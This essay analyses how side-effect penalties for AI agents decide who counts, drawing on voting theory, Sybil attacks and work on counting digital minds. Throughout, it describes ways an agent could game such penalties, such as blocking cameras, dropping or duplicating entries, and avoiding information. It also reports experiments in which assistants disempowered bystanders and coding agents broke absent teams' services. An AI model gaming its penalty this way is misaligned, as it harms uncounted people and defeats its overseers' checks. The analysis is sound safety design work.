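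A rule that covers only adults excludes at least everyone under 15, about a quarter of the world's population. Baum worries that farm robots that learn their values from humans alone could treat livestock even worse than people do now. He cites Hubbard's proposal to grant legal standing to AI systems with complex interaction skills, self-consciousness and the ability to pursue group benefits, and contrasts it with Yampolskiy's view that nobody should build AIs that would merit standing.

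Baum argues that a designer cannot leave the question of who counts to the AI, because any procedure for answering it has to start with somebody already counting. Women in the United States, for example, gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Similarly, if a robot asks everyone on its list whether to add the dog, the dog gets no vote. Under a side-effect penalty, an agent that decides who counts also has an incentive to keep the list short, since a shorter list often means a lower penalty.

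Designers can also have an interest in who is counted. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) points out that several definitions of standing are ethically defensible, so designers can pick whichever one gives the result they wanted. A company might have a respectable reason to limit its agent's penalty to effects on registered programs, while also knowing that its competitors' programs are unregistered.

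### What an agent gains by shortening the list

In the four-bystander example, dropping the injured bystander from the list takes both the total and the average loss to zero. If that bystander is still there, the agent can go on injuring them. Suppose it has three chances to do so, and each injury lowers the bystander's value by another 8 and earns 5 units of task reward. The table shows how the score changes before the task reward is added. The figures are calculated from the formulas, not taken from any of the papers.

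| Rule | One injury | Three injuries | Any number of injuries, bystander off the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total loss, weight 1 | −8 | −24 | 0 |
| Average loss, weight 4 | −8 | −24 | 0 |
| Lowest value | −8 | −24 | 0 |
| Total value | −8 | −24 | −10 |
| Total value, critical level of 5 | −8 | −24 | −5 |

Every rule deters the agent while the bystander is on the list, but the two loss-based rules and the worst-off rule offer no protection once the bystander is off it. The total of values still offers some, because dropping the bystander also removes the 10 that they contributed. That loss is enough to deter an agent that would gain 5 units by injuring them once, but not one that expects to gain 15 by doing it three times. Any rule that depends on a list the agent can change therefore fails if the agent expects enough conflicts with the same person. A robot has more to gain from excluding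 a colleague who shares its corridor every day than from excluding a visitor who passes through once.

The agent may be able to keep others off the list in less obvious ways than blocking a camera. If the software adds people only when the robot sees them, the robot can avoid looking at them. If a security robot's penalty leaves out attackers, the robot could stand in someone's way until they shove it and count as an attacker. If the penalty covers only programs with complex interaction skills, as in the first of Hubbard's criteria, the agent could cut a program's network access until the program no longer qualifies.

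Training could produce the same result without any such plan. Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training an AI's world model could make the model "convenient" but inaccurate, and so lead to wishful thinking. If a designer trained a robot's person detector and its policy together to raise a single score, a detector that overlooked injured people would lead to a higher score than an accurate one.

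The closest published description of the incentive is in Baum's 2024 paper, which distinguishes manipulating standing, or whose values count, in a system's design from manipulating it once the system is running. In his most extreme case, a system follows the values of everyone currently alive, and Baum notes that this may give someone who wants it to adopt their own values an incentive to kill people who disagree. Milder methods, taken from human elections, include telling rivals the wrong day to vote. He also warns that someone could use adversarial input, data altered to fool a system's pattern recognition, to change who the system identifies as having standing. In Baum's cases a person manipulates the AI, whereas a side-effect penalty gives the AI agent itself a reason to manipulate standing in the same ways.

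### Two studies of harm to those off the list

Yang and colleagues' grid worlds show what can happen to someone the designer never listed. A user and a bystander each walk towards goals that reappear elsewhere once reached, and an assistant moves boxes that may be in their way. One version of the assistant learns to maximize the user's empowerment, and the other infers the user's current goal and helps the user reach it.

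In one layout, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner by a box. The assistant can move any box at any time, but it learns to leave this one alone because the user's goal never appears in that corner. Adding the bystander to the counted set might not help, because with a do-nothing baseline the bystander is trapped in the baseline too and so has lost nothing. Yang and colleagues' measure detects the problem because it compares the assistant with one that acts at random, which will sometimes move the box.

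In another condition, the assistant can also freeze the bystander for three time steps. The goal-inferring version disempowered the bystander in 96 per cent of layouts, and the empowerment-maximizing version did so in 27 per cent. Neither objective counted the bystander, which left it exposed to harm, but this omission does not explain why the rates differed. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes it to stop them, while the other assistant's calculations already model the bystander as moving at random.

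They also made a preliminary attempt to count the bystander by adding its empowerment to the user's with equal weight. They tested this on 110 layouts, including 106 where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. The assistant must also know what each bystander is able to do, which is difficult when the bystander is a stranger who has just arrived.

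*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studies language-model agents that share a small code repository. Two agents have separate tasks and can each edit only their own team's files, but one agent's task requires a change to a file the other team owns. A reviewer normally handles such requests but stops responding. The agent that can edit the file may then make the change as a favour, although nobody has told it to and it gains nothing by doing so. Three other teams run services that may depend on the same files, but they have no agent present, and by default their losses don't affect anyone's score.

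Half of the tasks in the main experiment were traps, in which the obvious change breaks an absent team's service and a more careful change would help just as much. In one trap, a shared function pads codes to eight characters and one team needs ten. The owner can change the width for everybody, which is the harmful choice, or add a width option that defaults to eight. The tests the agents can see still pass after the harmful change. Across four models, 43.7 per cent of the favours completed on trap tasks harmed an absent team. The rate never exceeded 1.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but ranged from 25 to 75 per cent for the other three models, so the amount of harm again varied under the same scoring.

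Choudhury and colleagues then included the absent teams in the score, but only for one of the models, GPT-6-Luna, and only on trap tasks. After each task, both agents lost 10 points for every failed test belonging to an absent team, the same amount they earned for passing one of their own. The share of completed favours that did harm fell from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, and the share of tasks with a completed favour fell from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent.

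Each condition had 200 trap tasks, so readers can convert the published percentages into counts. In the last two rows, the agents received a report of the failures but lost no points.

| Condition | Favours completed | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 155 | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty for harm | 141 | 34 | 107 |
| Report naming the files responsible | 165 | 42 | 123 |
| Report tracing the exact change responsible | 174 | 36 | 138 |

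The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, while harmless ones became more common. The agents therefore seem mainly to have become more careful rather than less helpful, although in one example the owner withheld a favour that would have been safe. It's hard to attribute the improvement to the points themselves, because agents in the penalty condition also saw a running record of the harm they had caused, and agents that received only a report did about as well. Agents may have avoided harming the absent teams mainly because they learned that those teams existed and that something had broken.

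Both studies show harm to agents that nobody counted, but neither shows an agent deliberately excluding anyone. Yang and colleagues' bystander was outside the objective from the start, so the assistant had nothing to gain by excluding it. The coding agents could gain from excluding the absent teams once those teams counted, but they had no way to stop the teams' tests from running. An experiment on deliberate exclusion would need an action whose only effect is to switch off a team's tests. Researchers could then see whether agents use it more often when they are about to break something that belongs to that team.

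### Judging the future by today's list

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) addresses the related problem of agents that interfere with their own reward. In its approach, the agent judges possible futures by its current reward function, not the one it will have later. A designer could treat the list the same way. Before acting, the agent would predict how everyone on today's list will fare, including anyone the software will no longer see. Blocking the camera would then gain the robot nothing, because the person behind it is on today's list and their predicted loss is still 8.

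The main drawback is that the penalty leaves out newcomers. Suppose the robot plans its day at nine in the morning with four people on the list, all of whom will stay upstairs, and a visitor is due at noon. If the robot leaves the hall floor wet and the visitor falls, the fall adds nothing to the penalty. A fixed baseline leaves the same gap. Adding the visitor to the list at noon helps only with harms the robot can still avoid, and the floor is already wet. The designer could list likely visitors in advance, but would have to decide how much weight to give someone who may never come.

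Judging by today's list removes the agent's incentive to delete people, but it can give the agent a reason to keep newcomers off the list. Suppose the robot can earn 5 units in the afternoon by doing something that leaves the visitor 8 units worse off. If the visitor is on the list by then, the robot will pass up the chance. The morning's list gives the visitor no weight, so the robot, judging by that list, counts this as a loss of 5 units. It would therefore give up almost 5 units of task reward to stop the software from noticing the visitor.

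A designer can remove this second incentive by making the robot plan as if its list will never change. The robot then has no reason to interfere when the visitor arrives. But its plans become unreliable, because it may spend the morning preparing for an afternoon job it will refuse to do.

### Membership the agent cannot change

Another remedy is to take the list from a record that the agent cannot edit, such as a door log kept by another company or an operating system's record of which programs were running at midnight. Choudhury and colleagues' penalty worked roughly this way. It covered the absent teams that had tests, and the agents could not change which teams those were. But a service without tests would not have been counted. The other records would also have gaps, since the door log misses anyone who comes in through the fire exit and the midnight record misses any program started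 later.

If the penalty uses total loss, the designer can compensate by making the list far too long, because a listed agent that loses nothing doesn't add to the penalty. In the extreme case, the list has no limit and the penalty covers anyone the action harms. This resembles the "all affected principle", one of the positions Baum takes from political philosophy, which holds that everyone a decision affects should have standing. The agent would still have to find out whom its action affects. If the penalty uses average loss instead, the extra entries make each harm count for less.

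For definitions based on abilities or behaviour, the designer can ask what would have been true if the agent had done nothing. A program whose network access the agent cut would still have had complex interaction skills, so it stays on the list. The person who shoved the security robot would have walked past it, so they stay on the list too. This doesn't work for a program that the agent created, because that program would have had no abilities if the agent had done nothing.

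An agent may still be able to influence a record that it cannot edit. An AI office assistant with no access to the door log could cancel a visitor's appointment, so that reception never issues a badge and the visitor is not in the log even if they turn up.

Even a perfect list of names doesn't show how anyone is faring. If a listed person is out of sight, the designer has to decide what value to record for them. Keeping the last value seen lets the robot hide an injury by blocking the camera first. Penalizing the robot for a total loss whenever it loses sight of someone removes that opportunity but gives the robot a reason to follow people around and stop them from leaving the building.

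### Outside review

Someone other than the agent could also check the list. Baum argues that a rule about who has standing can't by itself prevent an agent from changing who qualifies. If all living adults have standing, killing one doesn't violate the rule, because a dead person no longer has standing. The objection has to come from somewhere else, such as the law or a separate ethical theory. Similarly, a robot that blocks its camera still obeys a rule to count everyone the camera sees. In 2024, Baum recommended watching for new developments and preparing remedies in advance, since the few systems that combined people's values were mostly research projects.

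If a reviewer has to approve every change to the list, newcomers are unprotected until the reviewer gets to them. The designer can avoid this by letting additions take effect at once and requiring approval only for removals. This works if the penalty is based on total loss, but if it is based on average loss, the agent can lower it by adding a thousand idle programs before anyone reviews them.

Having a reviewer approve removals also does nothing for people who were never on the list. To find them, the reviewer needs information that does not come from the agent, and could, for example, walk through the building and compare the people there with the names. These inspections take time and require a record of where everyone is, which some people may not want. They would find the neighbour and the dog but miss a visitor who came and went between two inspections.

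## Copies, splits and false identities

A reviewer checking that everyone in the building is on the list may find one person listed five times. If the software made an entry for each of that person's five user accounts, four of the entries are mistakes. It is less clear that any entry is a mistake if the five entries are for running copies of one program.

Duplicate entries can change the penalty even though nobody has arrived or left. In the table, the agent has injured one of the four bystanders, a loss of 8, and only the way the software lists them changes.

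| How the software lists the bystanders | Entries | Total loss | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each one once | 4 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| An unaffected one five times | 8 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| The injured one twice | 5 | 16 | 3.2 | 8 |
| The injured one merged with an unaffected one, values added | 3 | 8 | 2.67 | 8 |
| The same two merged, values averaged | 3 | 4 | 1.33 | 4 |

Listing an unaffected bystander five times lowers the average loss as much as bringing in four real newcomers. The agent would avoid listing the injured bystander twice because that makes the harm look worse, but a programmer might do it by accident. The largest loss stays at 8 whichever bystander is listed more than once.

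Merging can lower all three measures. If the software adds the values of a merged pair, it still records the full loss of 8 when the other member is unaffected. But if the action lowers one bystander's value by 8 and raises their housemate's by 6, the software records a loss of only 2 for the household.

Under rules that score people's values instead of their losses, an agent can raise its score by listing someone more than once. Listing an unaffected bystander five times instead of once raises the total value after the injury from 32 to 72. If the rule subtracts a critical level of 5 from each entry, the score rises from 12 to 32. Heitzig and Potham's measure of human power rewards merging entries, because every extra entry lowers it.

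A designer can undo a split by giving each of a person's five entries a weight of one fifth, which restores the total of 8 and the average of 2. But the software must know which entries belong to the same person, and anyone who gains from duplicates has a reason to hide that.

### False names in networks, auctions and votes

Economists and computer scientists have studied hidden duplicates in online systems, where creating a new identity may require only a new email address. When someone uses several identities to gain influence, they call it false-name manipulation or, in work on computer networks, a Sybil attack.

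Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* considers networks that store the same data on several remote computers so that one hostile computer can't destroy it. If one computer poses as several, the network may give it every copy. Without a trusted authority to certify identities, the network can only test whether the identities can together do something one computer could not, such as solve many puzzles at once. Douceur proves that a computer with $\rho$ times the resources of the weakest acceptable participant can present $\rho$ identities. If the tests come one after another, it can reuse its resources and present as many identities as it likes. A test that a smart doorbell can pass would therefore let an AI agent with a data centre pose as thousands of doorbells.

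In auctions where people can bid on combinations of goods, a bidder can use false names to pay less. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives an example in which the first bidder values each of two goods at 7 and the pair at 14, while the second wants only the pair and values it at 12. Under a standard rule, each winner pays the amount by which its presence reduces the value that the other bidders receive. Under one name, the first bidder wins both goods and pays 12. If it bids 7 for each good under a separate name, each name wins one good and pays 5, for a total of 10. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction of this kind can both remove every incentive to use false names and always give the goods to those who value them most.

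The loss is even greater in voting. Under majority rule, one supporter of option A can outvote two supporters of option B by creating two extra identities. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) describes every rule that treats the options alike and never rewards a voter for staying away or voting more than once. Such a rule picks an option at random with some fixed probability. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and picks the one that every vote ranks higher, or flips a coin between them if the votes disagree.

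When there are only two options, the best such rule picks the unanimous choice if there is one and flips a coin if there isn't. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) point out in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* that even if 100 voters prefer A and one prefers B, A has only a 50 per cent chance of winning.

If both options have the same number of votes, a rule that treats them alike must give each a one-half chance of winning. If one more vote for A raised A's chance, a supporter of A who had already voted would gain by voting again under another name. A rule that prevents this gain therefore can't let the extra vote, or any vote after it, raise A's chance.

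A cost for each extra identity changes this result. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, let everyone vote once for free and charge $c$ for each further vote, where getting one's preferred option is worth 1. An extra vote can now raise an option's chance by up to $c$ without rewarding false names. If A has $x_A$ votes and B has $x_B$, with $x_A \ge x_B > 0$, the best rule gives A a chance of

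$$\min\big(1,\ \tfrac12 + c\,(x_A-x_B)\big)$$

With a cost of 0.15, a vote of 3 to 1 gives A an 80 per cent chance. As the number of voters grows, the chance that this rule picks the true majority's choice approaches 1, because very close results become rare. Wagman and Conitzer (2014) extend the analysis to arbitrary costs.

This improvement depends on each voter bearing the cost of their extra votes alone. If supporters of the same option can share that cost, the best rule that still removes the incentive to cast extra votes is much less responsive to voters' preferences. When each extra vote costs 0.1 and each voter supports A with a probability between one third and two thirds, the rule contradicts the majority at least 40 per cent of the time in the limit of very large electorates.

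The cost of an identity can also be too low to deter false ones. In *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023) consider a reward of 10 divided equally among identities that cost 0.1 each. If others hold three identities, a participant gets 2.4 after costs with one identity and 3.8 with two. By the same formula, the participant gets the most, about 6.8, with 14 identities.

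For an averaged penalty, the charge needed to deter false entries also depends on the harm. With a penalty weight of 5, the first false entry in the four-bystander example lowers the agent's penalty by 2 units, so the charge must be at least 2 units. If the injury caused a loss of 80 instead of 8, the first false entry would lower the penalty by 20. A fixed charge per identity therefore works worst when the agent has done the most harm.

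Mazorra Roig and Della Penna also describe shrinking the total reward as more identities appear, so that no one gains by splitting. The equivalent for an averaged penalty is to raise its weight in proportion to the number of entries, which turns the average into a total.

### Ignoring duplicates or counting victims

The voting result has a close parallel for side-effect penalties, although none of these papers is about them. If a penalty depends only on the list of losses, and duplicating an entry never changes the penalty, then one loss of 8 must produce the same penalty as a thousand losses of 8.

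If the agent injures one of the four bystanders, their losses are 8, 0, 0 and 0; if it injures three equally badly, they are 8, 8, 8 and 0. Removing duplicates leaves just 8 and 0 in both cases, so the penalty can depend on whether anyone was unaffected, but not on how many people the agent injured. Once the agent has injured one bystander, it can therefore injure two more equally badly without increasing the penalty. The unanimity rule similarly depends on whether anyone disagrees, but not on how many do.

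But a side-effect penalty doesn't have to ignore duplicates completely. People invent identities in an election to gain influence, whereas an AI agent would invent entries to reduce its penalty, so the designer only needs a rule under which extra entries never reduce it. Penalizing total loss meets this requirement and also counts every victim.

The agent can still lower a total by merging entries. If a thousand victims each lose 8 and the agent can pass them off as one, the total loss falls from 8,000 to 8. Adding software to remove duplicates may therefore give the agent a new way to lower the total, especially if the agent supplies the evidence that two entries refer to the same victim.

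People or programs counted more than once may neither take part in the manipulation nor benefit from it. For example, counting an unaffected bystander five times does not help that bystander, but it takes protection away from the injured one.

People whom the penalty protects can also use false names, as voters do. Suppose the agent must slow down either Ana's service, at a loss of 8 to her, or Ben's, at a loss of 5 to him. If the penalty is the total of all recorded losses, the agent slows down Ben's. But if Ben registers his program twice, his recorded loss rises to 10, so the agent slows down Ana's instead. Using a total therefore removes the agent's incentive to invent entries, but Ben still has an incentive to do so.

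### What counts as one software agent

Ben clearly has one program, but it is harder to say how many agents there are when thousands of people talk to the same AI model. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses four candidates for what counts as one AI individual, drawn from the philosopher David Chalmers's work.

One candidate is the model itself, an abstract object that does not change during a conversation. Another is a physical instance, the model running on particular hardware. But one conversation may use several machines, and one machine may handle many conversations at once. A virtual instance belongs to one model and one conversation, so a conversation that switches models contains more than one virtual instance. Chalmers proposes the thread, a sequence of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before.

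The choice of what to count can change a penalty greatly. In an invented example, a company runs two models on eight machines, each running a copy of one model. There are 1,000 conversations in progress, 50 of which have switched models once. An AI agent slows down the whole system, and its software records a loss of 0.1 for each thing it counts.

| What the penalty counts | Number | Total loss |
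|---|---|---|
| Models | 2 | 0.2 |
| Physical instances | 8 | 0.8 |
| Threads | 1,000 | 100 |
| Virtual instances | 1,050 | 105 |

The unit being counted also determines how hard it is to create a false identity. Another physical instance needs hardware, but another thread may need only a new conversation. An agent whose penalty is averaged over threads could lower it by opening thousands of conversations and leaving them idle.

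*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) mainly counts the roles AI systems play for users. If one model on one cluster of machines is a virtual friend to a hundred people, Shiller counts a hundred digital minds. He defines a digital mind by observable traits, such as stable goals and a coherent personality, and leaves open whether it is conscious. He estimates that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though his 95 per cent range covers several orders of magnitude. Some of that uncertainty is about which products people will want, and better counting rules would not remove it.

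Shiller also describes a way to weight these minds. Each of five traits gets a score from 1 to 3, and the weight is the squared sum of the scores divided by 225. A system with the maximum sum of 15 has a weight of 1, and one with a sum of 7 has a weight of about 0.22. Shiller does not propose using these weights in a penalty, but if a designer did, replacing one system that scores 15 with two that score 7 would cut the combined weight from 1 to about 0.44. The agent would then receive less than half the penalty for harming both replacements as badly as it would have harmed the original.

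Another measure on Shiller's list is the amount of computation. Using it removes the reward for splitting, since five small programs that together use as much computation as one large program have the same combined weight. But it also gives an inefficient program more protection than an efficient one that does the same job, so an owner could get more protection by wasting computation.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask how society should combine the interests of thousands of near-identical instances of a digital mind. They point out that giving each instance one vote would hand most political power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. A side-effect penalty that adds up the harm to each instance would similarly favor programs that copy themselves. If an action harms all copies equally, a program that has made 1,000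 copies of itself gets about 1,000 times as much protection as one that has made none.

Copies can also diverge as they receive different inputs, and an agent could use this to hide harm. Suppose it copies a program with value 10, leaves one branch alone and cuts the other to 2. The baseline contains one program, but the outcome contains two with the same history. If the software treats the untouched branch as the original, the loss is 0, and a person-affecting rule ignores the other branch as a newcomer. Meacham's matching method would choose this pairing because it selects the least harmful of the otherwise acceptable pairings.

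The designer could instead compare both branches with the original, which gives a loss of 8. But if the agent made a thousand useful copies with value 9 each, the recorded loss would be 1,000, even if the original were untouched. Comparing only the worst branch with the original avoids that, but the agent could then harm every other branch as badly as the worst one without increasing the penalty.

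### Whom each remedy could wrong

A designer could require verified identities. Conitzer and Yokoo note that asking for something like a social security number would drive users away from most online services, because people worry about identity theft or prefer to stay anonymous. Limiting registrations from each internet address would be less intrusive, but many people may share an address. If the penalty left out everyone who failed such a check, it would stop protecting people without documents, people who need anonymity, and people whose housemates had already used up the limit for their address.

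The designer may not have to verify everyone. In *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, Conitzer proposes checking whether selected groups of reports came from different agents and discarding some of the reports if they did not. He works out when such checks remove the incentive to use false names. With an averaged penalty, a designer could check only the entries whose presence would make a harmful action worthwhile. In the four-bystander example, with a weight of 5 and 5 units of extra task reward, four extra unaffected entries lower the penalty from 10 to 5, which equals the extra reward, so the designer would need to check them at that point. The checks would still intrude on the people behind the entries, even though the agent has the motive to cheat.

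Splitting one owner's program into many would be pointless if programs were counted by principal, the person or organisation each acts for. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an AI agent that launches seventeen copies of itself to improve a home internet connection. The copies work with several other AI systems, and the home network ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission, though it is unclear which AI was responsible. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the original and its copies are one agent or eighteen, since all start identical but each has its own task and memory.

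They distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an AI's actions to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals. To provide both, they propose registered companies that humans own and AIs run. Each company would have a digital certificate, and the law would recognise an action as the company's only if it carried that certificate. The AIs in charge would have a reason to share control only with AIs whose goals matched their own, since others might waste the company's money.

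Arbel and colleagues want to determine who is responsible for harm, which differs from counting those who suffer it. If a penalty had one entry per owner, a hospital with 1,000 patient monitors would count the same as a hobbyist with one program. If each entry were an average over the owner's programs, a loss of 8 from disabling one of the hospital's monitors would count as only 0.008. Adding up the losses within each owner's entry would fix that but bring back the incentive to register the same program twice. A program whose owner had died or could not be found might not be counted.

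Counting by origin, with one entry for each underlying model, would be even cruder. A thousand assistants that share a model would count as one, even if each had spent a year working for a different person. An acting agent could also add an entry by retraining a model slightly and presenting the result as a new one.

A designer could instead keep a separate entry for every copy but give near-copies less weight. Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, asks whether living the same life $N$ times is worth $N$ times as much as living it once, or only about the same. He imagines isolated, conscious computer emulations of a person, run simultaneously or one after another, whose lives are identical because they have the same environment and random inputs. Making $N$ copies from one brain scan would probably be cheaper than scanning $N$ different people, so anyone who valued both equally would have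 a reason to make copies. Ordinary software copies would seldom meet Kent's conditions because they usually receive different inputs, so a designer would also have to decide how similar two copies must be for their weight to be reduced.

Whether a discount is reasonable may depend on the kind of loss. Scott Aaronson argues in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that deleting one copy of an emulated brain while others exist seems at worst like damaging property, since someone can restore it from a backup. That supports a discount for deleting one copy among many, but not for causing pain to a thousand conscious copies, because restoring a copy later would not undo the pain.

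A discount also gives the agent a reason to make its victims more alike. Suppose the first of several identical copies gets full weight and each of the others gets one tenth. Harming 1,000 different assistants by 8 each gives a total of 8,000. If the agent first resets them all to factory settings, at a loss of 1 each, and then harms the identical assistants by 8 each, the total is about 1,807. The designer can prevent this by judging similarity in the baseline, before the agent changes anything. Owners could still add trivial differences to their programs so that each gets full weight.

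With the same discount, harm to 1,000 identical copies counts about as much as harm to 101 different individuals. If every copy can suffer separately, the penalty leaves out about nine tenths of their suffering. But if the copies are only tools, counting each in full could lead the agent to injure a person to protect them. For example, the agent might have to choose between letting 1,000 identical programs lose 0.01 each and injuring the bystander, which counts as a loss of 8. Without the discount, the programs' losses add up to 10, so the agent would injure the bystander. With the discount, they add up to about 1, so the agent would spare the bystander.

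## Not knowing how many agents an action affects

The examples so far have used known numbers, such as four bystanders or a thousand copies, but an AI agent often has to guess. Suppose an AI office assistant is about to restart a shared server overnight. It may not know how many programs are running there. Even with a complete list, it may not know which of them the restart will interrupt, since some save their work every minute. It may also not know whether a given program belongs in the counted set. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. Shiller, for instance, notes that the amount of welfare at stake may not follow the number of digital minds.

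Most of the relevant research is about the value of populations, not side effects, so the penalty figures below come from applying its definitions to invented cases.

### Expected totals

A penalty on expected total loss treats all three unknowns in the same way. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that possible agent $i$ exists, counts and suffers a loss, and let $\ell_i$ be its expected loss in that case. The expected total is

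$$\sum_i \pi_i\,\ell_i$$

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a program is on the server, and a 40 per cent chance that the restart interrupts it if it is. The designer also thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its losses matter. If an interruption lowers its value by 10, it adds 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 10, or 1, to the expected total. (The last 50 per cent treats a moral question like a factual one, which not everyone accepts.)

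Because the expected total is a sum, the designer doesn't need to know the overall headcount or whether the chances are linked. If ten programs each have a 10 per cent chance of losing 10, the expected total loss is 10, whether exactly one of them is sure to lose 10 or there is a 10 per cent chance that they all do.

Some economists think that how outcomes are distributed between people should matter even when the expected sum is the same. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, 2023) discusses an example by Roger Myerson in which two people each have an even chance of getting 1 or 0. Under one option they always get the same amount, and under the other exactly one of them gets 1. The expected sum is the same for both options, but several authors prefer the one without inequality. A designer worried about catastrophes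 might have the opposite preference, choosing one certain victim over a small chance of ten.

### Expected averages

An average also requires information about the population size. Suppose one agent loses 8, and the population is either 2 or 10 with equal probability. The average loss is then 4 or 0.8, so the expected average is 2.4. A programmer might instead divide the expected loss of 8 by the expected population of 6 and get 1.33. The table shows how two actions the acting agent could take beforehand would change each figure, assuming it still causes the injury.

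| What the agent does first | Expected average | Expected loss divided by expected population |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4 | 1.33 |
| Fixes the population at 6 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Finds out the true number | 2.4, on average | 2.4, on average |

Under the expected average, the agent gains by making the population certain, for example by locking the doors when six people are inside. The victim still loses 8 and the expected population is still 6, but the agent no longer risks a population of 2, which would raise the average loss by much more than a population of 10 would lower it.

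Dividing one expectation by the other removes that incentive but rewards the agent for not knowing how many people there are. With a penalty weight of 1 and 5 units of task reward, an agent that doesn't count the people first has an expected score of 3.67. If it does count them, the software divides by the true number and the agent scores either 1 or 4.2, an average of 2.6, so it would give up as much as 1.07 units of reward to avoid finding out.

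An expected average also depends on who else exists when a harm occurs. *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected* (Gustafsson and Spears, 2023) shows this with two people and two equally likely states of the world. Bob exists in both states. Ann exists in only one, with a wellbeing of 1 under either option. One option gives Bob 1 if Ann exists and 7 if she doesn't. The other gives him 9 if she exists and 1 if she doesn't. Bob is the only person the choice affects, and an even chance of 9 or 1 is better for him than an even chance of 7 or 1. But the expected average is 4 for the option that is worse for him and 3 for the one that is better.

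Losses can produce the same result. Suppose a visitor has an even chance of joining a lone bystander. The agent can do its job in one of two ways: the bystander loses 8 if the visitor comes, or loses 6 if the visitor doesn't. The first loss is averaged over two people and the second over one, so the expected average losses are 2 and 3. The agent therefore chooses the first way, which risks the larger loss to the bystander.

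A designer could instead calculate each possible person's expected wellbeing, given that they exist, and average the results. Gustafsson and Spears show that this can rank an option higher even though it is certain to turn out worse. In their example, an option whose average wellbeing is 5 in one state and 1 in the other ranks above an option whose averages in the same states are 6 and 2.

### One agent or two

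The first formula of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, $\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$, is ambiguous because it deliberately leaves open how many agents there are. It gives 5 both for one agent whose value is equally likely to be 0 or 10 and for two agents with values 0 and 10, each given a probability of one half.

In one of the paper's examples, the acting agent can move a doll that other agents will later want to play with, each starting from a different entry point. Under this formula, it moves the doll closer to most of them. It would do the same if only one agent were coming and might enter at any of those points.

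The ambiguity is harmless if the number of agents is fixed and the designer wants an average. It matters if the number can change and the designer wants a total, because the two agents have a total of 10, while the single agent has an expected value of 5. It also matters if the designer cares about the worst-off, because one of the two agents is certain to have nothing, while the single agent has an even chance of having 10.

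The agent-indexed formula in the same paper can separate these cases. If every affected agent has a coefficient of 1, ignoring the acting agent's own entry, the formula gives 5 for the single uncertain agent and 10 for the pair. With coefficients of $1/n$, the sum is again 5 in both cases, but the worst-off version still gives 5 for the single agent and 0 for the pair.

This repair requires the designer to know $n$. If someone might not exist, the designer could list them anyway, with a value of zero if they don't exist. Someone with a 10 per cent chance of existing, and a value of 10 if they do, then adds 1 to the indexed sum. In the worst-off version, however, that 1 may be the lowest entry on the list. The acting agent would then put someone who probably doesn't exist ahead of an injured bystander whose value is 2.

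### Counting only agents that probably exist

Software that detects people often reports someone only when its confidence passes a threshold. Suppose an action could affect ten possible agents, and each has a 30 per cent chance of existing and would lose 4 if it exists. The expected total loss is 12. If the software counts only agents that are more likely than not to exist, it counts none of the ten, so the counted loss is zero.

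With a weight of 1 and 5 units of task reward, an agent with this threshold acts and expects to score 5. Suppose it can first look and see exactly who is there, without losing any reward by looking. Every agent it sees will count in full. It can then score above zero only if it finds at most one agent, which has a probability of about 15 per cent, so its expected score falls to 0.26. It would therefore give up as much as 4.74 units of reward to avoid looking.

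An agent that uses the expected total has the opposite incentive. If it doesn't look, it faces an expected penalty of 12, so it does nothing and scores 0. Looking raises its expected score to 0.26, because it can then go ahead in the few cases where the harm is small or absent.

An agent that maximises its expected score can't expect to do worse by getting free information, because it could always ignore the information and act as it would have without it. This assumes that getting the information changes only the agent's beliefs, that the agent updates those beliefs correctly, and that its objective stays the same. It also assumes that the penalty depends on real losses. If the software penalises only losses to agents that appear in its log, even an ideal expected-value agent gains by keeping affected agents out of the log.

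### Worst cases and precaution

A designer who is afraid of missing someone can make the software more cautious. It could count anyone with at least a 10 per cent chance of existing. It could use the highest plausible probability for each agent instead of the best estimate. Or it could assume the worst case, in which all ten exist.

The table compares these rules for the same ten possible agents. In the last column, the acting agent has taken a precaution, such as moving the server restart to a holiday, when each program is much less likely to be running.

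| Rule | Counted loss at about 30% (range 10% to 50%) | Counted loss at about 1% (range 0% to 3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 12 | 0.4 |
| Count in full above 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Count in full from 10% | 40 | 0 |
| Highest plausible probability | 20 | 1.2 |
| Worst case | 40 | 40 |

The worst-case rule gives the agent no credit for the precaution, because it is still possible that all ten programs are running. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest a worst-case formula for avoiding rare disasters, and it works the same way. In the doll illustration, it makes the acting agent minimise the distance for whoever starts furthest away.

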